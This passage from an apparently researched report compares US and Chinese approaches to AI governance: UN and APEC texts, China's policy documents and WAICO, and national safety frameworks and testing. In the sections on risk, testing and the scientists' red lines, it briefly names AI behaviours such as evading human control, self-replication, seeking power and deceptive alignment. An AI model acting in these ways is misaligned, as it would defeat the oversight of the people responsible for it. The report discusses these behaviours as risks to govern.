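China's main argument for working through the UN is that it includes more countries. Fu called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Most of the countries that AI will affect have no frontier developers and were not among the 28 at Bletchley. If a few rich countries write the rules, the rest will have to follow standards they had no part in making. Fu also warned that American restrictions would divide the world over AI standards and rules. A single forum might prevent that division.

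The Foreign Ministry still holds this position now that Beijing has a direct channel to Washington. In September 2026, Guo Jiakun called for a central UN role and also described the bilateral dialogue as an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The argument about representation is a good one, and it also suits China. Developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly, where neither power has a veto, and many of them want the training, infrastructure and technology that the Chinese resolution offers. A forum in which they set the agenda will probably spend more time on American export controls than on Chinese models. Supporting the UN has also required little of China so far, because nothing the Assembly has adopted would let an outsider inspect a Chinese laboratory or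 delay a Chinese release. It is unclear whether Beijing would still want a central UN role if the Assembly adopted such measures. Besides backing the UN, China is promoting a new organisation of its own, WAICO.

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose duties on every member state, and both powers have a veto there. So far it has only discussed AI. On 23 September 2026, the day Xi's state visit to the United States began, the heads of two American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the Council on the technology's risks, the Associated Press reported. The briefing did not commit members to anything. A binding resolution would need both the United States and China to vote for it or abstain, which the American position since 2025 makes very unlikely.

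### APEC, from Gyeongju to Shenzhen

APEC members make decisions by consensus and carry them out voluntarily. Neither the United States nor China can be outvoted there, as the United States was in the UN General Assembly, so an APEC text on AI shows what both were willing to endorse.

APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Regan's *China’s Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* reports that Trump had flown home after meeting Xi and that Bessent stood in for him. The initiative (APEC, 2025) opens with AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" and lists innovation, productivity, competitiveness, prosperity and resilience. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi used the meeting to argue for WAICO, which he said could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international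 community". The initiative was about economic cooperation and did not take up his proposal.

China chaired APEC in 2026 and sought further agreement on AI. In July it hosted a forum below leader level in Chengdu, which produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). The statement uses the term AI freely and encourages members to share experience of responsible development. When senior officials met in Dalian in August, China's proposals for the summit included a leaders' text on AI and the digital economy, according to APEC (2026). By mid-November it had drafted a statement on how AI and the digital economy could improve human well-being. The draft called for wider use of AI but also for action against the risks of unsafe development, El Balad reported.

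Two days before the leaders' meeting ended, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and had discussed its safe deployment and responsible use, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

The leaders' text of 19 November was less substantial than his remarks suggested. In the *Shenzhen Outlook*, which APEC (2026) issued in place of the usual declaration, the passage on innovation refers to "digital and emerging technologies" rather than AI. The abbreviation appears there only in the title of the Gyeongju initiative, which the leaders commend. They support "responsible approaches" and encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of new technologies. They therefore agree on misuse, but only in very general terms. The list does not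 include unsafe development, which China's draft had mentioned, or loss of control. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted that observers had expected AI regulation to be one of China's two main priorities as chair, and that the text only praised APEC's discussions.

China's separate statement became, in altered form, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, in which APEC leaders promise to retrain workers, protect their rights and help small firms adopt new tools. Those aims are useful, but they are labour policy and have little bearing on the dangers that governments met at Bletchley to discuss.

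Trump's vocabulary seems to be the reason the APEC text doesn't mention AI. Jiji Press (2026), a Japanese news agency, reported that the Americans had wanted to call the technology "super intelligence" and that other members apparently would not agree, so the drafters replaced AI with a phrase that covers almost anything digital. The Russian state outlet Vesti (2026) nevertheless quoted the leaders as warning against the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other new technologies", where the English text has only "digital and emerging technologies". Washington and Beijing avoid this problem in their bilateral talks by issuing separate readouts, but APEC had to produce a single text.

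## What does China propose for governing AI worldwide?

China has set out its proposals for governing AI in three policy texts and one treaty. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Shanghai Declaration and the Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2024 and July 2025, both at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2026, on the eve of the next conference, 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In all four, China expresses concern about safety and demands wider access to AI. Its language on danger has become vaguer since 2023, while its offers of training, computing power and free models have grown.

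### The Initiative, October 2023

Xi presented the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General a few days later, in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The agenda items at the head of the letter range from sustainable development to the treaty that bans biological weapons, which suggests how broad the Initiative is.

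The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has four passages that bear on severe risk:

- Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.
- Countries should promote testing "based on AI risk levels" and manage each category of system accordingly.
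- They should work together to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI.
- All countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

These are sensible principles, and the first is as strong as anything at Bletchley. But China did not define human control or explain how a developer would demonstrate it. It also did not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

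The passages on development are longer and more combative. In them, China argues that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It wants suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and the public to be able to get AI "under open-source terms". China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats commonly use "unilateral coercive measures" to refer to American sanctions and export controls.

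At the end of the Initiative, China said it supported discussions within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on development, security and governance.

### The Shanghai Declaration, July 2024

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the Shanghai Declaration was meant to extend the Initiative and put its principles into practice. The Declaration is more diplomatic than the Initiative. The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), uses "we agree" throughout, as an agreement between governments would, but it lists no signatories and ends by looking forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry.

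On severe risk, the drafters kept the tests based on risk levels and the pledge to stop terrorists from using AI. They added a promise to share methods of testing and certification with international organisations and professional institutes. They dropped the Initiative's clause on military AI and its clear sentence on human control. The nearest equivalent to that sentence is a line about using AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", which covers the tools of governance and places no requirement on developers of frontier models.

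The proposal also leaves room for each government to do as it likes. It calls for countries to write laws and set up tests "in light of their national conditions", and for industry to have "timely and agile self-discipline norms".

On development, the declaration repeats the demand for equal rights, adds a "right of all countries to independent development", and asks for a fair distribution of AI infrastructure. It replaces the earlier attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures with a request to "avoid technical barriers", but adds an objection to "discriminatory and exclusive data training". The tone is probably milder because the declaration was meant to win support from foreign governments and companies, and accusing one of them would have made that harder. The United States had also backed China's resolution at the UN that same week.

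China also shifted from supporting a new institution to supporting the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI.

### The Action Plan, July 2025

A year later, the conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most of its 13 points are about building and spreading AI. The opening refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", but nearly all of the detail on safety is in point 10.

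China's plan added calls for sharing information about safety risks and developing an "emergency response" to them, an idea close to the incident channel that China agreed on with Washington 14 months later. It also called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and systems for tracing AI services to prevent misuse. The plan kept the earlier calls for testing and for managing AI by category and tier.

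But the Action Plan sets only a general aim of "controllability" and has no sentence on human control. It doesn't mention terrorists or armed forces. Someone who read only this plan could conclude that China's main safety worries were data security and unreliable products.

The text is far more specific about development. China urged leading AI countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared data. It encouraged "bold experimentation" and wanted governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also backed the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

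Point 12 includes a proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If two countries recognised each other's assessments, a developer that passed in one would not have to repeat the process in the other. This would save poorer countries the cost of testing every model themselves and make Chinese models easier to export.

The table compares the three texts on the main points.

| Subject | Initiative (2023) | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
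|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision", in tools that prevent AI risks | "Controllability" as a general aim |
| Testing | By risk level | By risk level, to suit national conditions | By risk, with shared information and emergency response |
| Terrorist misuse | Joint prevention | Joint prevention | Misuse in general only |
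| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Absent | Absent |
| Technology barriers | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | "Avoid technical barriers" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Open-source AI | Public access to AI technologies | Absent | Shared platforms, with safety guidelines |
| Role of the UN | Talks on a new institution | Main channel | Main channel, including the panel and the Global Dialogue |

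None of the three documents contains the phrase "human rights", which appears in the American resolution of March 2024. China referred instead to the "rights and interests of humanity" and to respect for each country's social system.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal to delegates, many from developing countries, and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted WAICO at the APEC summit that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

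Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China on 16 July 2026. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO is therefore not a UN body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the ceremony, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

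Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from an entertainment site, is an unlikely place to find the full list of founders, but its ten African countries match the count in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relied on Reuters. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By region, the 37 are:

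- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia, then Sudan, Tanzania and Togo.
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, then Brunei, Iran and Vietnam.
- **Europe and the Caucasus:** Belarus, Russia and Serbia, then Georgia.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, then Dominica.

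By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members. The Business Times' *Waico*, a commentary from Singapore, points out that the original 29 included no member of the G7 or the EU. Some members are close partners of Beijing or under American sanctions, but not all are. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had also signed the Bletchley Declaration. India, which also signed the declaration, is on neither list of WAICO signatories.

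WAICO's powers are less clear than its membership. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Klerk, a Russian business news site, adds that WAICO will help members align their national strategies and run joint research and teaching projects. Neither account mentions a power to inspect laboratories, license models or penalise members.

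Standards can still matter a great deal. If 38 countries adopt the same technical specifications for public services, a company whose products already meet them has an advantage in all 38. China is also the only member with AI developers near the frontier of the field, so its engineers are likely to do much of the drafting.

The founding agreement is a treaty, so signing it was only the first step. Xinhua reported that the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve it and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing.

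It is unclear whether the treaty is in force for its members. Klerk wrote that it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gave the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance. Treaties of this kind usually take effect once a set number of countries have approved them, and two would be very few for an organisation of 38.

### The offer to developing countries

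China's proposals amount to a bargain with the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China offers them help with building and using AI, and hopes they will support an order centred on the UN in return. Both halves of the bargain appear together in each proposal, though none sets them out as a contract. In July, Xi described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

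The offer has become more specific. On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation in eight areas. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists more high-quality data, better access to computing power and open-source development among them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that China also promised at the same conference to provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world".

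Anybody can download an open model and run it on their own machines. A ministry in Zambia or Laos could adapt one to local languages without sending its citizens' data abroad, and no foreign company or government could later switch it off. The ministry would still need chips, electricity and trained staff, which is why China talks about capacity-building as well as models.

In 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that global governance could not become fairer unless the countries of the Global South built up their capacities together. He also said that every country has a right to the basic means of developing AI independently, on a path that suits its own conditions. The Serbian newspaper Kurir published his remarks as *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*.

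The help comes with few visible conditions. China does not ask recipients to change their political systems, and a country can download a Chinese model without joining WAICO or voting with China. In turn, the Action Plan contains no budget or delivery dates, so a government that supports China at the UN can't hold it to a particular number of data centres. Recipients may also become dependent on Chinese suppliers for maintenance and upgrades, which would be hard to reconcile with the independence Guo described.

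In 2023 China wanted to discuss a new institution within the UN, but it has since founded WAICO outside it. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is its depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has accepted it. Klerk reports that WAICO will treat the UN as the central forum, and Guterres evidently didn't regard it as a rival. Even so, a developing country that takes a technical question to WAICO in Shanghai rather than to the UN in Geneva strengthens China's organisation more than the UN's.

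### Limits on China's own developers

None of the three policy texts would stop a Chinese company from training or releasing a model. The closest they come to a limit is the Initiative's sentence on human control, which is addressed to developers everywhere but includes no threshold, deadline or outside check. China has a separate domestic safety framework but has not offered to let other countries verify how its companies apply it. Zhipu's promise in Seoul to hold back models that are too risky went further than anything China has proposed to other governments in these texts.

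China's support for open models also conflicts with its wish to keep AI away from terrorists. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it, users can remove many of its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. The Action Plan seems to address this problem by calling for safety guidelines for open-source communities and limiting the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. But it doesn't define "sensitive", so it's unclear whether the limit would cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

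China's programme does not include the slower pace at the frontier that some heads of American AI companies called for in September 2026. Its July plan was designed to increase the supply of data and computing power, and none of its three earlier texts calls for a slowdown or pause. These documents predate the September calls, so they are not a reply to them, but China kept to the same course afterwards, ratifying WAICO in November and inviting more countries to join. Its September understandings with Washington set no limits on development either.

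Guo's claim of a right to develop AI does not by itself rule out a slowdown, because limits on the most advanced models would affect only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, and would not affect Zambia's or Serbia's plans. A pause that froze everyone in place would preserve American companies' lead, and Chinese officials, who already face export controls, could easily see it as another barrier. China could catch up if only American companies slowed down, but a slowdown on both sides would require a way to check each other's laboratories, which China's proposals don't include.

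### Safety, influence or both

Chinese officials say that their proposals respond to a shared danger. The strongest evidence for that is the Initiative, in which China called for human control of AI before anyone had asked it to at a summit. China then accepted the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. Xi raised human control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, which suggests that China had not abandoned the principle when it left it out of the Action Plan. China also has ordinary reasons to worry, since terrorists with a capable model, or a model that nobody can stop, would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else.

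Others see mainly a bid for influence. Outlook Business described WAICO as China's attempt to challenge American influence over the rules for AI, and a headline in the Italian newspaper La Verità said that China wants to dictate them (*La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). On this view, the clauses on technology barriers matter most. A commentary accompanying PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO and American export controls as two competing paths for governing AI.

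Good evidence supports this reading too. La Verità reported that, at the July 2026 conference, Xi criticised restrictions on advanced chip exports and said that developing AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. He also warned against stretching the concept of national security too far, which The Business Times took as an obvious rebuke to American policy. The parts of China's programme that have moved fastest, an organisation in Shanghai and the spread of Chinese models, are also those that bring it the most influence.

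Influence is a more convincing motive for WAICO than relief from export controls. The organisation is much better suited to shaping standards and winning customers and votes than to getting controls lifted. The governments that control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, chiefly those of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, have not joined, and WAICO has no way to change their minds. China also toned down its written criticism of coercive measures after 2023, although Xi has continued to criticise them in speeches.

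The Business Times commentary comes closest to combining the two explanations. It says Washington and Beijing are making a practical effort to put guardrails around their technology contest, and also argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This combined view fits the record best. A government can fear losing control of AI and also want its own companies to supply AI to Africa, and China has so far rarely had to choose between the two. Where these aims have conflicted, as they do over open models, China has favoured distribution.

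If WAICO's members agreed on a common safety test for frontier models, with results that other governments could see, almost all of the burden would fall on Chinese companies.

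## Which AI risks do both sides name?

The papers that Americans and Chinese write for their own countries' officials and companies now name much the same severe risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that people can no longer control. The two countries must agree on what to test for before they can run the same safety test, and summit declarations are too vague to help much with that. They differ sharply over political content, and American developers publish far more about how they test for these severe risks.

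### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations, court decisions and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents and three of the American ones, which are reports on models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the rest came from governments, and two are draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

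The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risks and safeguards they mentioned. They adapted their list of labels from Georgetown University's AGORA database to cover eight kinds of risk and 13 kinds of safeguard. The label "dangerous capabilities", for example, covers abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication. A passage could have several labels. The researchers collected 430 quotes, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

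Two of the authors then independently judged how closely the countries agreed on each item, and settled their own disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
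| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
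| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree more about risks than about safeguards. Seven of the eight risks reached at least moderate overlap, compared with eight of the 13 safeguards. The two risks with strong overlap are the least dramatic and are ordinary consumer protection concerns. Both governments want users to know what they are dealing with and want systems to work as they should.

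Dangerous capabilities matter most for a deal on severe risk, but agreement on them, graded "moderate" overall, varied considerably by topic. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on CBRN weapons, though American authors raised them more often. There was some agreement on cyberattacks, since Chinese standards-writers mentioned that AI could write malware. Both sides also wanted to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chinese authors said little about persuasion. They mentioned self-replication and evasion of human control, but American authors discussed both much more widely.

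The two sides also sometimes classified the same danger differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, tested models on more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals. It listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in a category of illegal material that also included gambling and pornography. The test checked whether a chatbot would produce forbidden text. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed the harder question of how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet.

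### What a count of mentions cannot show

Siddiqui and colleagues did not publish how often each risk came up. Their counts are by type of document, and they graded the overlap by their own judgement. They chose not to calculate how consistently different coders applied the labels. Even a full count would be weak evidence of how seriously a government takes a risk, because a long white paper yields more quotes than a short law, and a sentence in a company brochure counts as much as a duty in a regulation.

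The American half of the sample also depends heavily on Biden's order. Executive agencies account for 161 of the 189 American quotes (85 per cent), and many of those come from the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the paper came out. The authors acknowledge this and expect some continuity between administrations, but their grades describe an American policy that no longer exists in that form.

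The evidence from China can also change quickly. In 2024, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a draft standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. A researcher who collected documents a few months later would have found one fewer mention. The removal does not mean that Chinese officials had stopped worrying about these weapons.

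Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and so has some interest in finding common ground. The authors caution, however, that an area of agreement is not necessarily the most useful subject for talks.

### One word for safety and security

Translation makes it harder to compare the risks each side names. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety (preventing accidents) or security (protection against enemies and crime). In October 2025, a group of American and Chinese experts noted in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) that the word "does not map cleanly" onto American ideas of AI security. They associated those ideas with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber operations and loss of control.

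The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a Chinese official who promises it may have in mind a faulty robot, a data leak, a bioweapon or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The English title of China's main framework on the subject uses "safety", but "security" would be equally correct. Two delegations could therefore agree to cooperate on AI *anquan* while meaning different risks.

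"Loss of control" is just as hard to define. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the word and distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer direct and manage. A chatbot that behaves badly but that an engineer can switch off would fit only the first description, and most Western specialists would not call that loss of control.

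American terminology has also changed. The Trump administration has avoided the word "safety" in much of its AI policy, and on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order gave them 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### Three newer texts

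China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre issued it. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research institutes helped write it. The framework isn't binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue that it is written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. They also argue that Chinese officials turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials do. Chinese officials had already done this with the parts of the first version on labelling AI-generated content.

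The United States has no single equivalent. The nearest is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. It is a programme for federal agencies, and a small part of it deals with safety. It has 103 recommendations and the declared aim of winning a race for "global dominance", according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and it creates no new legal duty. The companies promised four layers of control:

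- They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats".
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive the reports.

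The wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until then, each company can pick its own auditor. Business Standard reports that the accord sets no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

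The table compares the three texts on four risks.

| Risk | China's Framework 2.0 (2025) | US AI Action Plan (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans keep the final decision; emergency shutdown mechanisms | Research on control and on how models work | Companies monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking |
| Cyber misuse | Automated attacks and criminals' "malicious models" | Government evaluation of frontier models | Companies monitor and control |
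| Biological and chemical misuse | Developers keep sensitive data out of training | Government evaluation; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Companies monitor and control |
| Political content | A central concern | Against state censorship; neutral models for federal agencies | Absent from the four layers |

The Chinese text is the most explicit about loss of control. It puts human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI and proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against risks to human survival. The Action Plan calls for research on controlling models and understanding their inner workings, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems they can't predict. The accord's four commitments don't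 use the phrase "loss of control", but they address it with a promise that models will not break into computer systems "in unintended ways". That promise is more concrete than anything in the Chinese list, since an auditor could look for break-ins.

Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest shared concern. The Chinese document warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese admission that modern training gives models knowledge with military uses. The document proposes keeping sensitive data out of training, while the Action Plan relies on testing models and checking who buys synthetic DNA. These methods could be used together.

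Both countries also worry about hackers, but China's drafters connected that danger to open models. They warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a popular model could spread to everything built on it. The only remedy they proposed was better assessment of how such flaws spread, which will do little about criminals who alter a model on purpose. The Action Plan also strongly encourages American developers to release open models, so Washington has the same conflict as Beijing between promoting these models and guarding against hackers.

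The two sides differ on content. Control of politically sensitive material has driven China's binding AI rules so far, according to Sheehan and Singer, who do not expect that to change. The US Action Plan presents free speech as a principle of AI policy. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that a companion order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that favour accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality". The order also sets conditions on what a model may say, but only for models the government buys, whereas the Chinese rules apply to services for the general public. No plausible agreement would cover content, and negotiators would do well to keep it out of any definition of AI safety.

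The Chinese framework covers more than the American texts in other respects. Its nearly 30 risks include unemployment, pressure on energy supplies and emotional dependence on chatbots. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the framework's five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". Regulators are to grade a system by how intelligent it is, what it does and how many people use it. The scheme resembles the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul in 2024, but the framework is too general for a developer to use it to decide when to stop.

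### Who tests for severe risks?

American developers publish the most about testing. Google DeepMind's rules of February 2025 set "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do serious harm without further safeguards. The company promised to evaluate how close its models are to those levels. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* covers misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable policies and publish test results with their main models. The companies still choose the levels and run most of the tests themselves, a weakness that the accord's outside auditors are meant to address.

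Chinese companies publish less on these dangers. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, Baichuan reported tests of alignment and general ability but none of dangerous capabilities. Tencent cited the American evaluations and simulated attacks on its own models. The nearest Chinese equivalent to DeepMind's rules is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

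Chinese companies that offer AI services able to influence public opinion must file security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration, so the regulator may see test results that the public does not. A national standard for these services took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of the text. But the regulator is mainly interested in content. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. In January 2026 the CAICT's report on industry practice described defences against AI risks as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult.

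The public bodies are even less alike than the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models, some of them under voluntary agreements with developers. The Action Plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security, a job on which it might one day cooperate with Chinese counterparts, and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 covered both security flaws and political bias. Chinese officials are unlikely to see a body that checks for party talking points as a neutral partner.

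In June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the US government another way to vet the most advanced AI models for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that officials can examine a model for up to a month before its release, but only if the developer agrees. ArentFox Schiff's *Trump’s New AI EO* explains that the government gets access before other approved users, with protection for the developer's trade secrets. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Without the published framework, Chinese officials would have had no more information than the advocates about how Washington tests for biological threats.

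China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions. They launched it around the Paris summit in February 2025 to give China an equivalent of the American and British institutes. It has mainly represented China abroad and brought experts together and, unlike CAISI, has no role in testing models for the government. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. If that happens, CAISI's counterpart will be a treaty organisation with no known laboratory. American and Chinese scientists who want to compare test results may find it easier to work through the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the CAICT.

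### The scientists' red lines

Experts in unofficial talks have gone further than either government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists and governance specialists from China and the West. They first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, where they called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, things that no AI system should do:

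- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power or influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these.

The Turing Award winners Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, were among those who signed the red lines. The fifth, on deception, is the most interesting because testers could not check the other four if a model could deceive them. The red lines also cover the subjects that Chinese company papers tended to neglect, such as self-replication and deception.

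The signatories include some of the most eminent people in the field, but they signed as individuals. Several of the best-known Western participants are Canadian or British, so the dialogue is not strictly between Americans and Chinese. The red lines are also hard to apply as written. A tester would need to know how much help with a weapon is "substantial", or what counts as a system improving itself when engineers already use AI to write code for its successors. The group returned to this problem in Shanghai in July 2025 and asked governments for red lines that others could verify.

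Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that governments could use such work as a starting point for agreeing which dangers every developer must test for and what the limits should be. This is sensible because an official can more easily amend a list that Chinese and Western scientists have already accepted than propose a new one to a rival.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

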